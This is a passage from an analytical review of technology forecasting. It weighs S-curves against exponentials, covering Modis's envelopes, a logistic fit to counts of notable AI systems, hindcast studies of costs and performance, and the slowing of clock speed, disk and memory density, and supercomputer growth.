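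He accepts that computing will reach a final limit, set by the amount of intelligence that matter and energy can support, but he doesn't expect it to happen this century. Modis is also writing about the next several decades, so they disagree about how far away the limit is.

Kurzweil's historical evidence is that engineers have found a successor to the existing computing paradigm four times out of four. This makes a fifth success plausible, but it is little guide to how large the gain will be or how soon it will come. He predicted too early a date for the replacement of flat circuits, the fifth paradigm, since chipmakers were still making them denser in 2026. That error helps his case in one way, because the paradigm lasted longer than he thought.

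Modis replies that Kurzweil has overlooked the envelope, the large S-curve that a chain of small ones traces out. In a subsection he wrote for *Forecasting* (2020), Modis describes S-curves as fractal, meaning that a large one can be broken down into a series of smaller ones. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the construction of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. But both chains had to level off because the number of stable elements and the room for railways in Italy are limited, so these examples can't show that every chain levels off.

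Modis also has a way to find how far an envelope has progressed without measuring its height. In his construction, the small curves are longest and tallest in the middle of the envelope and shrink toward both ends. A forecaster can therefore compare the length of the current product cycle with the longest one so far and look up the envelope's level of saturation. The table gives some of his values.

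| Length of the current cycle, relative to the longest | Saturation if cycles are getting longer | Saturation if cycles are getting shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

For example, a worker who loads computers onto trucks might notice that the product names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. According to Modis, the worker could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

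Modis applied the method to Microsoft's Windows, measuring each version's life by the time until the next release. Windows XP, released in 2001, had lasted longest. Vista lasted 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 would last 53 percent as long if its successor arrived in 2012, as it did. These ratios are between 0.41 and 0.70, so he concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted. He placed XP at the center of a symmetrical envelope and expected the process to end by the late 2020s, about when he expected Moore's law to end. A lull of about 20 years would follow the period of rapid growth, and a new chain might slowly begin around 2030.

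The next few releases contradicted the pattern. Windows 10 came out in July 2015 and Windows 11 in October 2021, more than six years later, while XP had lasted a little over five years. By Modis's method, the center of the envelope would move from about 2004 to about 2018, and the end would move even further. The method depends on the length of the longest cycle, and a forecaster can't be sure that the longest cycle has already happened.

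The Windows example also lacks a quantity that could saturate. Modis measured only the time between releases, which depends on Microsoft's marketing and on delays in development. Even if cycles had kept getting shorter, that could have meant the company was innovating faster.

Burg and Ausubel's waves allow a better test, because they have heights as well as dates. In Modis's construction, the tallest step comes in the middle of the envelope. The wave centered on 2008 added about 8 million transistors per square millimeter, 12 times as many as all earlier waves combined, and TSMC's pulse then added well over 100 million. By this measure, density had not passed the middle of its envelope by 2020. The gaps between midpoints, which were 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years, give no clear indication either way.

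Modis may be right that the envelope has a ceiling, but the chain doesn't show how high it is, because an S-curve that is less than half complete barely constrains estimates of its ceiling.

Modis (2026) has since extended the argument to technology as a whole in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. He fits the timing of major milestones, from fire to artificial intelligence, to the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, and concludes that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow.

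### A multi-logistic model of AI development

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a multi-logistic curve to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023, as recorded by Our World in Data. It uses three waves, to match the three periods of enthusiasm for AI that historians usually distinguish, and estimates the curve's parameters by least squares.

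The first wave has its midpoint in 1957 and adds 15 systems. The second has its midpoint in 1993 and adds 63. The third, the era of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, has its midpoint in mid-2024 and adds 1,665. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough. The total in 2040 would be about twice that in 2023. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

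The three waves fitted much better than a single logistic curve or an exponential. They scored 169 on the uncorrected Akaike criterion, against 371 for the single logistic and 444 for the exponential. But the log-periodic power law, a formula from research on financial bubbles, also scored 169. It describes growth that accelerates, with oscillations, toward a critical date. The three waves had a smaller average percentage error, 3 percent against 15, but on this criterion there is almost no reason to prefer a curve that levels off to one that accelerates.

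The midpoint of the third wave is also suspicious. The data end in 2023, and the fitted midpoint comes about a year later. Sandberg and colleagues found that logistic fits to unfinished growth have this bias and tend to put the midpoint near the present. Jin and colleagues checked their result against the cumulative number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023 and again found a midpoint around 2024. They treat this agreement as confirmation, but the same bias would produce it, because both series end in 2023.

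Jin and colleagues also fitted single logistic curves to the number of internet users and to the average number of transistors in new GPUs. Both curves come close to their ceilings after 2035, which they interpret as a coming shortage of data and computing power. These ceilings, too, are estimated from growth that has not yet levelled off. People who are already online can also keep producing data after the number of users levels off, and a company can use more GPUs even if each one has no more transistors than before.

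Even a correct forecast of the number of notable AI systems would not predict what AI can do. The count gives a minor program and a major advance the same weight, and it depends on which systems the compilers consider notable. The fitted cumulative curve levels off as the number of new notable systems falls from a peak of about 96 a year in 2024 to about 10 a year by 2040. Capability could keep rising throughout that period if a few companies built fewer but much stronger systems.

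Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs to arrive before the third wave runs out, as happened with the previous two. If growth continues past 2040, they could attribute it to a fourth wave. Their forecast would be easier to test if they had specified in advance what counts as a fundamental breakthrough.

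## Tests of which curve predicts technology best

A curve that fits past data closely can still forecast badly, for example if it is overfitted. In a hindcast, which is a stricter test, the researcher fits the curve to the early data only, extends it, and measures how far it misses the later data.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts on the costs of 62 technologies. One formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, made cost depend on both the date and the total amount produced so far. It fitted the early data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Date and total production usually rise together, so many mixtures of the two fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts.

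A hindcast is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because the researcher already knows the outcome and may, even unintentionally, choose technologies or curves that fit the later data.

Even hindcasts are uncommon. Tsai and colleagues read 327 papers on extrapolating technology trends and found only 25 that both described their methods and data clearly and tested their forecasts on held-back data. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (2024), Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues examined several recent forecasting models, some of them S-curves, and warned that overfitting, biased data selection and ad hoc assumptions often make such forecasts unreliable.

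### The Step And Wait model

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested bounded and unbounded curves against each other. They collected data on 26 technologies in six markets (lighting, computer storage, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries) and tested the models on 25 of them, leaving out one that had only a single observation. The data cover 804 technology-years, each being one technology's record for one year. For each technology, they tracked the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps and bytes per square inch for storage, as measured in the best product on sale.

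Their own model, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays level for a while and then jumps. One part predicts the size of the next jump, and the other predicts the wait before it. Both parts first combine the technology's own past jumps and waits with the typical values for the other technologies. A technology with no history gets the typical values, and its own record counts for more as it accumulates jumps. The model then adjusts the predictions for five characteristics, including the year the technology was introduced and the number of competing technologies.

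The model's forecast is a staircase with no upper limit. For magnetic storage, the average predicted wait between steps is 1.25 years and the average predicted step is 0.35 in natural logarithms, a 42 percent improvement. The staircase therefore rises by 0.35/1.25, or 0.28, a year, which is about 32 percent. For optical storage, the model predicts a step of 1.28, or 3.6-fold, about every 11 years.

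Sood and colleagues compared Step And Wait with eight other models. An exponential represented both Moore's law and Kryder's law, a similar rule for hard disks. The logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves represented S-shaped growth. Two models, like Step And Wait, predict irregular steps. The Gupta model was adapted from research on when shoppers buy and how much, and the Tobit II model estimates the chance of a step each year. The last two were a regression on the technologies' characteristics and a "naïve" forecast that performance would not change.

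### Errors over five years

Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and fitted the models to the earlier years. They explain in an appendix that they also used information from other technologies to fit the exponential and S-shaped curves, so that Step And Wait would not be the only model with that advantage. They shifted each rival curve to pass through the last observation before the test period.

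Each forecast's score is its average error over the five years, on a logarithmic scale. An error of 0.20 corresponds to a forecast about 22 percent too high, and an error of 0.69 to one twice the true value. The first two columns of the table give the median error across technologies, first without and then with the adjustment for characteristics. The last column gives the mean of the adjusted errors published for the 25 technologies.

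| Model | Median, unadjusted | Median, adjusted | Mean, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| No change | 0.24 | | |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Regression | | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Step And Wait has the lowest median error, and the forecast of no change has the second lowest, ahead of every other model, adjusted or not. Many of these technologies hardly improve in five years. Incandescent bulbs, for example, gained only 1 or 2 percent a year over their history. For five of the 25 technologies, Step And Wait's error was zero to two decimal places, apparently because performance stayed level and the model correctly predicted a long wait.

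Step And Wait did much worse on some technologies that were improving. For LEDs, magneto-optical disks, laser printers and optical fiber, its forecasts missed by a factor of more than three on average. Misses that large raise the mean error but not the median, and by mean error Step And Wait, the logistic and the exponential are practically tied. Step And Wait is therefore good at identifying technologies that aren't improving, which is useful to a manager choosing between technologies, but the test doesn't show that it is better at predicting fast growth.

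The comparison between the logistic and the exponential is also inconclusive. The logistic did much better without the adjustment, with a median error of 0.27 against 0.45, but the exponential did very slightly better with it. The unadjusted logistic may have beaten the exponential just by predicting less growth, rather than by estimating the ceilings correctly, since a forecast of no change did better than both.

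### Kryder's law and computer storage

Under Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, the data stored per square inch of a hard disk increases 1,000-fold every 10.5 years, doubling about every 13 months. Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage density took an average of 28 months to double over the period they studied. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies density by about 600 and the second by about 20.

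Kryder's law reportedly doesn't hold even for magnetic storage, but this result rejects a particular rate of growth, not exponential growth in general. A long-run average also can't show whether storage density grew at Kryder's rate for part of the period.

The table gives the adjusted errors of four models for the five kinds of storage.

| Storage technology | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz | Step And Wait |
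|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Optical | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Magneto-optical | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Holographic | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Semiconductor | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

For magnetic storage, the logistic and the exponential had the same error, as one would expect if the fitted ceiling was too far above the data to affect the forecasts. Step And Wait did slightly better than both, but two other models did better still. Step And Wait did worse than the exponential on three of the five technologies. The logistic clearly beat the exponential only on holographic and semiconductor storage, and this is weak evidence because both technologies entered the data in 2002, which left at most three years of data on each for fitting the models.

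David Rosenthal, who works on the economics of long-term data storage, asked whether this study should make him give up Kryder's law. In *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), he points out that magnetic disks had by far the shortest waits of any technology in the sample and some of the smallest steps. Their record is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a staircase and a smooth exponential give similar forecasts. He also notes that the data end before floods in Thailand disrupted disk production and the industry ran into trouble with its next recording method. The five-year test therefore came too early to show how accurate either kind of model would have been during those setbacks.

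Rosenthal also argues that people who store data care about bytes per dollar, not bytes per square inch. Higher density accounts for only about three-quarters of the fall in cost per byte. A new generation of disks starts out expensive and gets cheaper over several years. In April 2013, the cheapest 4-terabyte drive he found cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, while the cheapest 3-terabyte drive, from the previous generation, cost 4.3 cents. Even if density rises in steps, the lowest price per byte can fall fairly smoothly, so he considers a continuous curve appropriate for his purposes.

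### Wright's law

The studies that favor exponentials mostly forecast cost. One of the rules they test is Wright's law, which many energy models also assume. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying airplane manufacturing:

y = B·x^(-w)

Here y is the unit cost, x is cumulative production (the total number ever made), B is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of x reduces the cost by the same fraction, 1 - 2^(-w). If w is 0.32, the reduction is 20 percent, so if the first unit costs 100 dollars, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

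Wright's law sets no floor on cost, but it does predict that cost reductions will slow if adoption levels off and sales stop growing. A factory that makes the same number of units every year doubles its cumulative production between years 1 and 2, then between years 2 and 4, then between years 4 and 8. If each doubling reduces cost by 20 percent, each reduction takes twice as long as the one before.

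If cumulative production grows exponentially, it doubles at equal intervals, so under Wright's law the cost falls exponentially too. Wright's law then gives the same forecast as a generalized Moore's law, in which the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage a year. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare Wright's law and Moore's law with several others. From every possible starting year for each technology, they fitted the laws to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Their formula for the typical error implies that a forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

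Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws were hard to tell apart from the data. Nagy and colleagues write that a proper test needs more technologies whose production did not grow exponentially. The hindcasts also favored Wright's law by using actual production figures for the later years, which a real forecaster would not have. Someone using the law today has to forecast production first, perhaps with an adoption curve, and any error in that forecast carries over to the cost forecast.

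### How forecast errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how uncertain an exponential cost forecast should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t-1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n. The shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost and applies the average past rate of change. A trend line fitted to all the data instead implies that an unusually expensive year is a temporary departure from the line.

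If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast is

E² = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The term τ comes from new shocks, which partly cancel one another. The term τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift wrongly, an error that pushes the forecast in the same direction every year and so dominates in the long run. (Farmer and Lafond add a correction because K is itself an estimate, which matters when m is small.)

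The data on transistor cost give a drift of -0.50, or a fall of 39 percent a year, and a K of 0.24. The table shows the typical forecast error based on these figures, first with all 37 yearly changes on record and then with only five.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 37 past changes | Typical error with 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
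| 20 | 3.8 | 11 |

Over ten years the same trend would reduce the cost about 150-fold, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 2.4 or even 3.7 is still useful.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies for independent shocks, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. After they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well.

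Two of their results bear on whether costs level off. Forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes in their main comparison. If rates of improvement had been steadily declining, older data would have been misleading and a short history might have worked better. But more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted. This would happen if some technologies were approaching a cost floor, though few of the series were long enough to test such distant forecasts.

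Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, applied the same method to Wright's law, using 51 products. Wright's law forecasts, which again used the actual later production figures, were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. Their data on transistors show why the difference was small. Cumulative production grew by about 79 percent a year, and each doubling reduced the cost by about 45 percent. Together, those rates imply that the cost should fall by 39 percent a year, as it did.

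Exponential growth in cumulative production is common because cumulative production is smoother than annual production. A bad year for sales reduces that year's production a lot but hardly changes the total ever made. This smoothness makes Wright's law hard to tell apart from a simple trend over time.

### Faster-than-exponential growth in information technology

Over longer periods, even an exponential may underestimate progress in computing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, measured the performance and performance per dollar of storage, data transmission and calculation. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, to machines such as mechanical calculators.

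They fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ·(α + β·t))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year and the curve becomes infinite at a definite date, like von Foerster's population curve. The estimated λ was negative and statistically significant for all six series.

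The result doesn't show that computing is heading for such a date, and Nagy and colleagues say that the margins of error are too wide to estimate one meaningfully. They also fitted two curves that never become infinite: an exponential whose growth rate changes once, and a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, as Kurzweil had proposed. The three faster-than-exponential curves fitted the data too similarly to choose between them, but their forecasts differed enormously.

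This paper contains no hindcast or logistic fit, and it warns that goodness of fit alone is "a dangerous criterion" for choosing a curve. Its data include only record-breaking machines, so when one technology falls behind, another replaces it in the series. The results therefore describe the whole succession of computing technologies, and each one could still follow an S-curve. A recent plateau would also be hard to see, because years without a new record add no points to the chart.

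### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the five studies.

| Study | What it measured | Logistic included? | Tested on later data? | Treatment of stalled or vanished technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and colleagues | Performance of 25 technologies | Yes | Yes, over five years | Kept stalled ones; left out a technology with only one observation |
| Nagy and colleagues, 2011 | Six measures of performance and performance per dollar | No | No | Dropped technologies once others overtook them |
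| Nagy and colleagues, 2013 | Cost of 62 technologies | No | Yes | Had no rule against stalled ones, but required ten years of unbroken data |
| Farmer and Lafond | Cost of 53 technologies | No | Yes, up to 20 years | Dropped 13 of 66 for lack of significant improvement |
| Lafond and colleagues | Cost of 51 products | No | Yes, up to 20 years | Made the same exclusions and also required growing production |

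Only Sood and colleagues included a logistic curve in their comparison. The other studies show that exponentials forecast costs reasonably well, but can't show that exponentials do better than S-curves. A falling S-curve that levels off far below the observed costs might have forecast them just as well.

The choice of technologies also favored exponentials in the cost studies. Farmer and Lafond excluded crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity, among others, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full period. A forecaster midway through that period could not have known which technologies to exclude. The filter removed no computer hardware, so it matters more for claims about technology in general than for claims about chips. But hardware makes up only a small part of the data. Many of the series describe chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so they provide little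 evidence of how computing will develop. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is probably strongly biased because it comes from published examples of falling costs.

Some of the remaining disagreement between tests arises because some measure performance and others measure cost. The efficiency of a lamp has a physical maximum, and extra pixels on a monitor stop being useful when the eye can't distinguish them. Manufacturers can still make the same lamp or monitor more cheaply. A logistic curve can therefore fit a product's performance while an exponential fits its cost.

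Researchers who favor exponentials for a technology's cost can, without contradiction, favor bounded curves for its adoption. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis supervised by Lafond, Farmer and Matthew Ives, uses S-curves to forecast the spread of energy technologies.

Both simple curves may also leave out how a system's progress depends on its components. Tsai and colleagues describe two comparisons, on the height of concrete skyscrapers and the performance of passenger aircraft, in which a third model forecast better than either the logistic or Moore's law. It used the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting species, to link the progress of a system, such as an aircraft, to that of a component, such as its engines. Computers depend on their components in a similar way. Their review also lists a comparison on computer processors, but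 only between the linked model and Moore's law, not the logistic.

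## Which measures of hardware have levelled off

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace." In 2014, Rieber checked this claim in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. They found that processor clock speed had stopped growing exponentially in 2004, that the prices of two kinds of memory were falling more slowly than before, and that hard-disk prices had been roughly flat since 2011. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. They added that Kurzweil already knew about the change in clock speed and usually bases his argument on price-performance.

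When growth in a measure slows, the measure may be nearing a ceiling, it may have switched to a slower exponential, or it may have paused before returning to its old rate of growth. A slower exponential appears on a logarithmic chart as a straight line with a gentler slope. For the first few years the chart looks much the same in all three cases, so a forecaster needs to know why growth slowed.

### Clock speed and Dennard scaling

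A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740,000 steps per second. Its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, or 3.8 gigahertz. Clock speed had grown by about 30 percent a year for 33 years. Twenty years later, Intel's Core i9-14900KS could briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz, a gain of about 2.5 percent a year. At the old rate, processors would now run at more than 1,000 gigahertz.

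Before 2004, chipmakers got higher clock speeds almost for free by shrinking transistors. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers halve every dimension of the transistor and also halve the voltage. The capacitance halves, V² falls to a quarter, and the smaller transistor can switch twice as fast. Each transistor then uses a quarter of the power, and four times as many fit in the same area. The chip is faster and has more transistors, but it gives off no more heat. This is Dennard scaling, and it works only if the voltage keeps falling.

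| When every dimension halves | Voltage halves, clock doubles | Voltage stays, clock doubles | Voltage and clock stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Voltage squared | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Leakage slowed the fall in supply voltage. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, and that threshold has to come down with the supply voltage or the transistor will switch slowly. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts the threshold drops. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.3 in 2004, which reduced the square of the voltage about 15-fold. They have since fallen to around 0.7 volts, reducing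 the square only about threefold more.

Once the voltage had nearly stopped falling, chipmakers stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip. As the last column shows, even a chip with the same clock speed produces more heat if all the added transistors are active. Part of the chip therefore has to stay off or run slowly, a problem known as dark silicon. Rieber and Muehlhauser thought it might slow the growth of computations per dollar as well.

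Clock speed now looks like a finished S-curve, but a logistic curve would have predicted it poorly. If the ceiling is 6.2 gigahertz, clock speed passed 1 percent of it in 1993 and 49 percent in late 2002. Between those dates it grew by about 49 percent a year, faster than its long-run average, whereas a logistic curve's percentage growth falls as it approaches its midpoint. A symmetrical curve would have reached 99 percent of the ceiling by about 2012. Intel's fastest mainstream desktop processor that year reached 3.9 gigahertz, or 63 percent.

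The semiconductor industry didn't expect the slowdown in clock speeds. Kurzweil's 2005 book included a projection of clock speeds through 2016 based on the industry's 2002 roadmap, and according to Rieber and Muehlhauser, actual speeds fell far short of it.

The ceiling on clock speed comes from heat, not from how fast a transistor can switch. Enthusiasts have run Intel processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium. The ceiling applies to silicon processors with ordinary cooling, and a different material or much better cooling could raise it.

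### Single-thread speed

Single-thread speed is how fast one core executes one sequence of instructions. It matters for programs that can't divide their work among cores. It equals the clock speed multiplied by the average number of instructions the core completes per clock cycle, so it can keep rising after clock speed levels off.

John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate in their textbook *Computer Architecture* that processor speed on standard test programs grew 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. Growth then slowed to 23 percent a year until 2011, 12 percent until 2015 and 3.5 percent until 2018. Anyone who fitted a sigmoid to those figures would have concluded that growth was nearly over.

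Growth in single-core speed has since picked up, at least at some companies. On Geekbench 6, a widely used test, one core of Apple's M1 from 2020 scores about 2,350 and one core of its M5 from 2025 scores about 4,200, a gain of about 12 percent a year. This rate and the earlier 3.5 percent come from different tests and different makers' chips, so the two series don't form one curve, but the slowdown evidently wasn't permanent. Intel's manufacturing delays at the time probably account for part of the earlier low figure.

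Apple's rate of improvement may not last. More than half of the gain from the M1 to the M5 came from raising the clock speed from 3.2 to about 4.6 gigahertz, and it can't go much higher.

The number of instructions per tick is hard to raise because many instructions need the results of earlier ones. A core can guess which way a program will branch and start later instructions early, but each improvement in this takes more transistors than the last. By a rule of thumb named after Intel's Fred Pollack, a core's speed is proportional to the square root of its transistor count. A core with four times the transistors is then only twice as fast, while four separate cores can do up to four times as much work if the program can be divided.

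Roman and Bertolotti describe clock speed, power and single-thread speed as having reached "a plateau (or significant slowdown)". Clock speed has plateaued, while single-thread speed has kept growing exponentially, but at a much lower and less steady rate than before.

### Disk storage

The density of magnetic disks followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart from 1971 to 2009, as Rosenthal noted in *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW*. In Sood and colleagues' model, density grows by about 31 percent a year.

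In 2011 the disk maker Seagate introduced a drive that stored one terabyte on each of its platters, the spinning disks inside. In January 2025 it announced one with 3.6 terabytes per platter, for drives of the same standard size. Density has grown by about 10 percent a year since 2011, doubling roughly every seven years. At the earlier rate, a platter would have held about 40 terabytes by 2025.

A disk stores each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains. Smaller bits need smaller grains, but ordinary heat can flip a very small grain and erase the data. Manufacturers can choose a material that is harder to flip, but then the recording head can't write to it. They solve this by warming each spot with a laser while the head writes, a method called heat-assisted magnetic recording. Rosenthal described the change to this method as a difficulty in 2013, and Seagate didn't start shipping such drives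 in large numbers until about 2024.

The fall in disk prices slowed at the same time, for a different reason. The cost of a gigabyte had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and Rieber and Muehlhauser found them still comparatively flat in 2014. They attributed the slowdown, "at least for now", to the floods.

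The floods interrupted the fall in drive prices and for a few years hid a lasting slowdown. If they had been the only cause, prices should have returned to the old trend once the factories recovered, but they fell more slowly. The cheapest drive Rosenthal found in April 2013 cost 4.3 cents per gigabyte, and in 2022 the backup company Backblaze was paying about 1.4 cents. Prices therefore fell by about 11 percent a year, close to the rate at which density was improving. The two rates should be close if density accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in cost, as David Rosenthal's colleague Daniel Rosenthal found.

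### Memory

Rieber and Muehlhauser cite an earlier edition of Hennessy and Patterson's textbook for the history of the capacity of DRAM chips, which make up a computer's main memory. For 20 years, capacity per chip quadrupled every three years, growing 59 percent a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years, or 41 percent a year, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once, or 19 percent a year. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar had also slowed, after being almost exactly exponential for many years.

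DRAM chip capacity has continued to grow at the slower rate. The largest chips held 4 gigabits in 2010, and Samsung introduced a 32-gigabit chip in 2023, so capacity doubled three times in 13 years, or grew about 17 percent a year. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge has to be large enough for the chip to read reliably. As engineers make the capacitor narrower, they have to make it taller, and tall, thin capacitors are hard to manufacture.

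The price of SRAM, the faster memory built into processors, was also falling more slowly by 2014, after a steep drop in the 1980s. SRAM takes up processor area, so its cost depends on the size of each memory cell. TSMC's cells didn't shrink between its 5-nanometer process and the main version of its 3-nanometer process, which looked like a limit. They then shrank by about a sixth in the 2-nanometer process.

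The price of DRAM has recently risen. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that demand from AI data centers has created a shortage of memory chips and raised their prices, which could slow the development of AI. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55 to 60 percent in the first quarter. If the price per bit normally falls in step with the growth of chip capacity, a rise of that size would reverse almost three years of price declines.

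The rise in DRAM prices during the shortage is not evidence of a technical limit, because the chips have not become worse. Memory makers can build more factories, as disk makers could after the floods, though a new factory takes years. DRAM prices should therefore fall again, but perhaps not at the old rate. Disk prices did not return to their earlier rate of decline after the floods, and growth in DRAM capacity per chip had slowed long before the shortage.

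### Supercomputers

Since 1993 the TOP500 project has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The combined speed of the first list was a little over one trillion operations a second. By June 2013 the total had grown by about 84 percent a year, to 223 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports a total of 19,570 petaflops for November 2026, which means growth of about 40 percent a year since 2013. In the latest six months the total rose by only 4.4 percent.

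The fastest machine on the TOP500 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops with 13.8 million cores, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever. At that rate, with two lists a year, replacing all 500 would take about nine years.

The total on the list depends on how many large machines people build and choose to enter, as well as on the technology. Some growth no longer appears on the list, and according to 翁, the organizers say that growth has moved to "AI factories". Companies that own such clusters have little reason to enter them, and *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running the test as a distraction for the companies.

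According to Epoch AI estimates reported by 翁, the world's AI chips are now equivalent to more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s, and the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 15 million of them have a peak speed of about 15,000 exaflops.

The TOP500 total isn't directly comparable with the AI chips' total, because it counts slower 64-bit operations. El Capitan, the second-fastest machine, scores 1.809 exaflops on the standard test and 16.7 on one that allows lower precision, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). If the whole list sped up by the same factor, it would total about 180 exaflops. The AI chips' total would still be about 80 times as large, though this compares their theoretical peak with measured speeds. The slowdown on the list therefore isn't evidence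 that the world is running out of ways to build large computers.

An earlier prediction of a ceiling for supercomputers has already failed. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, derived it from Amdahl's law, under which a program's sequential work limits the speedup from extra processors. Végh estimated that starting, stopping and coordinating a supercomputer takes at least one part in 100 million of a benchmark run, which would limit the speedup to a factor of 100 million. With processors that each perform 10 billion operations a second, the ceiling would be one exaflop, and Végh questioned whether anyone would reach even that.

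Five machines have now passed it. LineShine's processors each have 304 cores and a peak speed of 60.3 trillion operations a second, according to Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*. The whole machine therefore has a peak of about 2.74 exaflops, and it achieved 80 percent of that in the test. By Végh's formula, the sequential part of the work must have been about 1.8 parts in 100 million, which is still above his minimum. But each core can perform almost 200 billion operations a second, 20 times as many as he assumed, which raises the ceiling in his calculation to 20 exaflops.

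Végh had allowed for this by writing that faster processors would raise the limit. As with the lithography forecasts, the formula was sound, but the figure for then-current equipment went out of date.

Clock speed rose by only 7 percent in ten years, from 1.45 gigahertz in the cores of Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, to 1.55 gigahertz in LineShine's. The number of cores rose by 29 percent. LineShine's cores are faster mainly because each can perform 128 operations per tick, 16 times as many as TaihuLight's 8.

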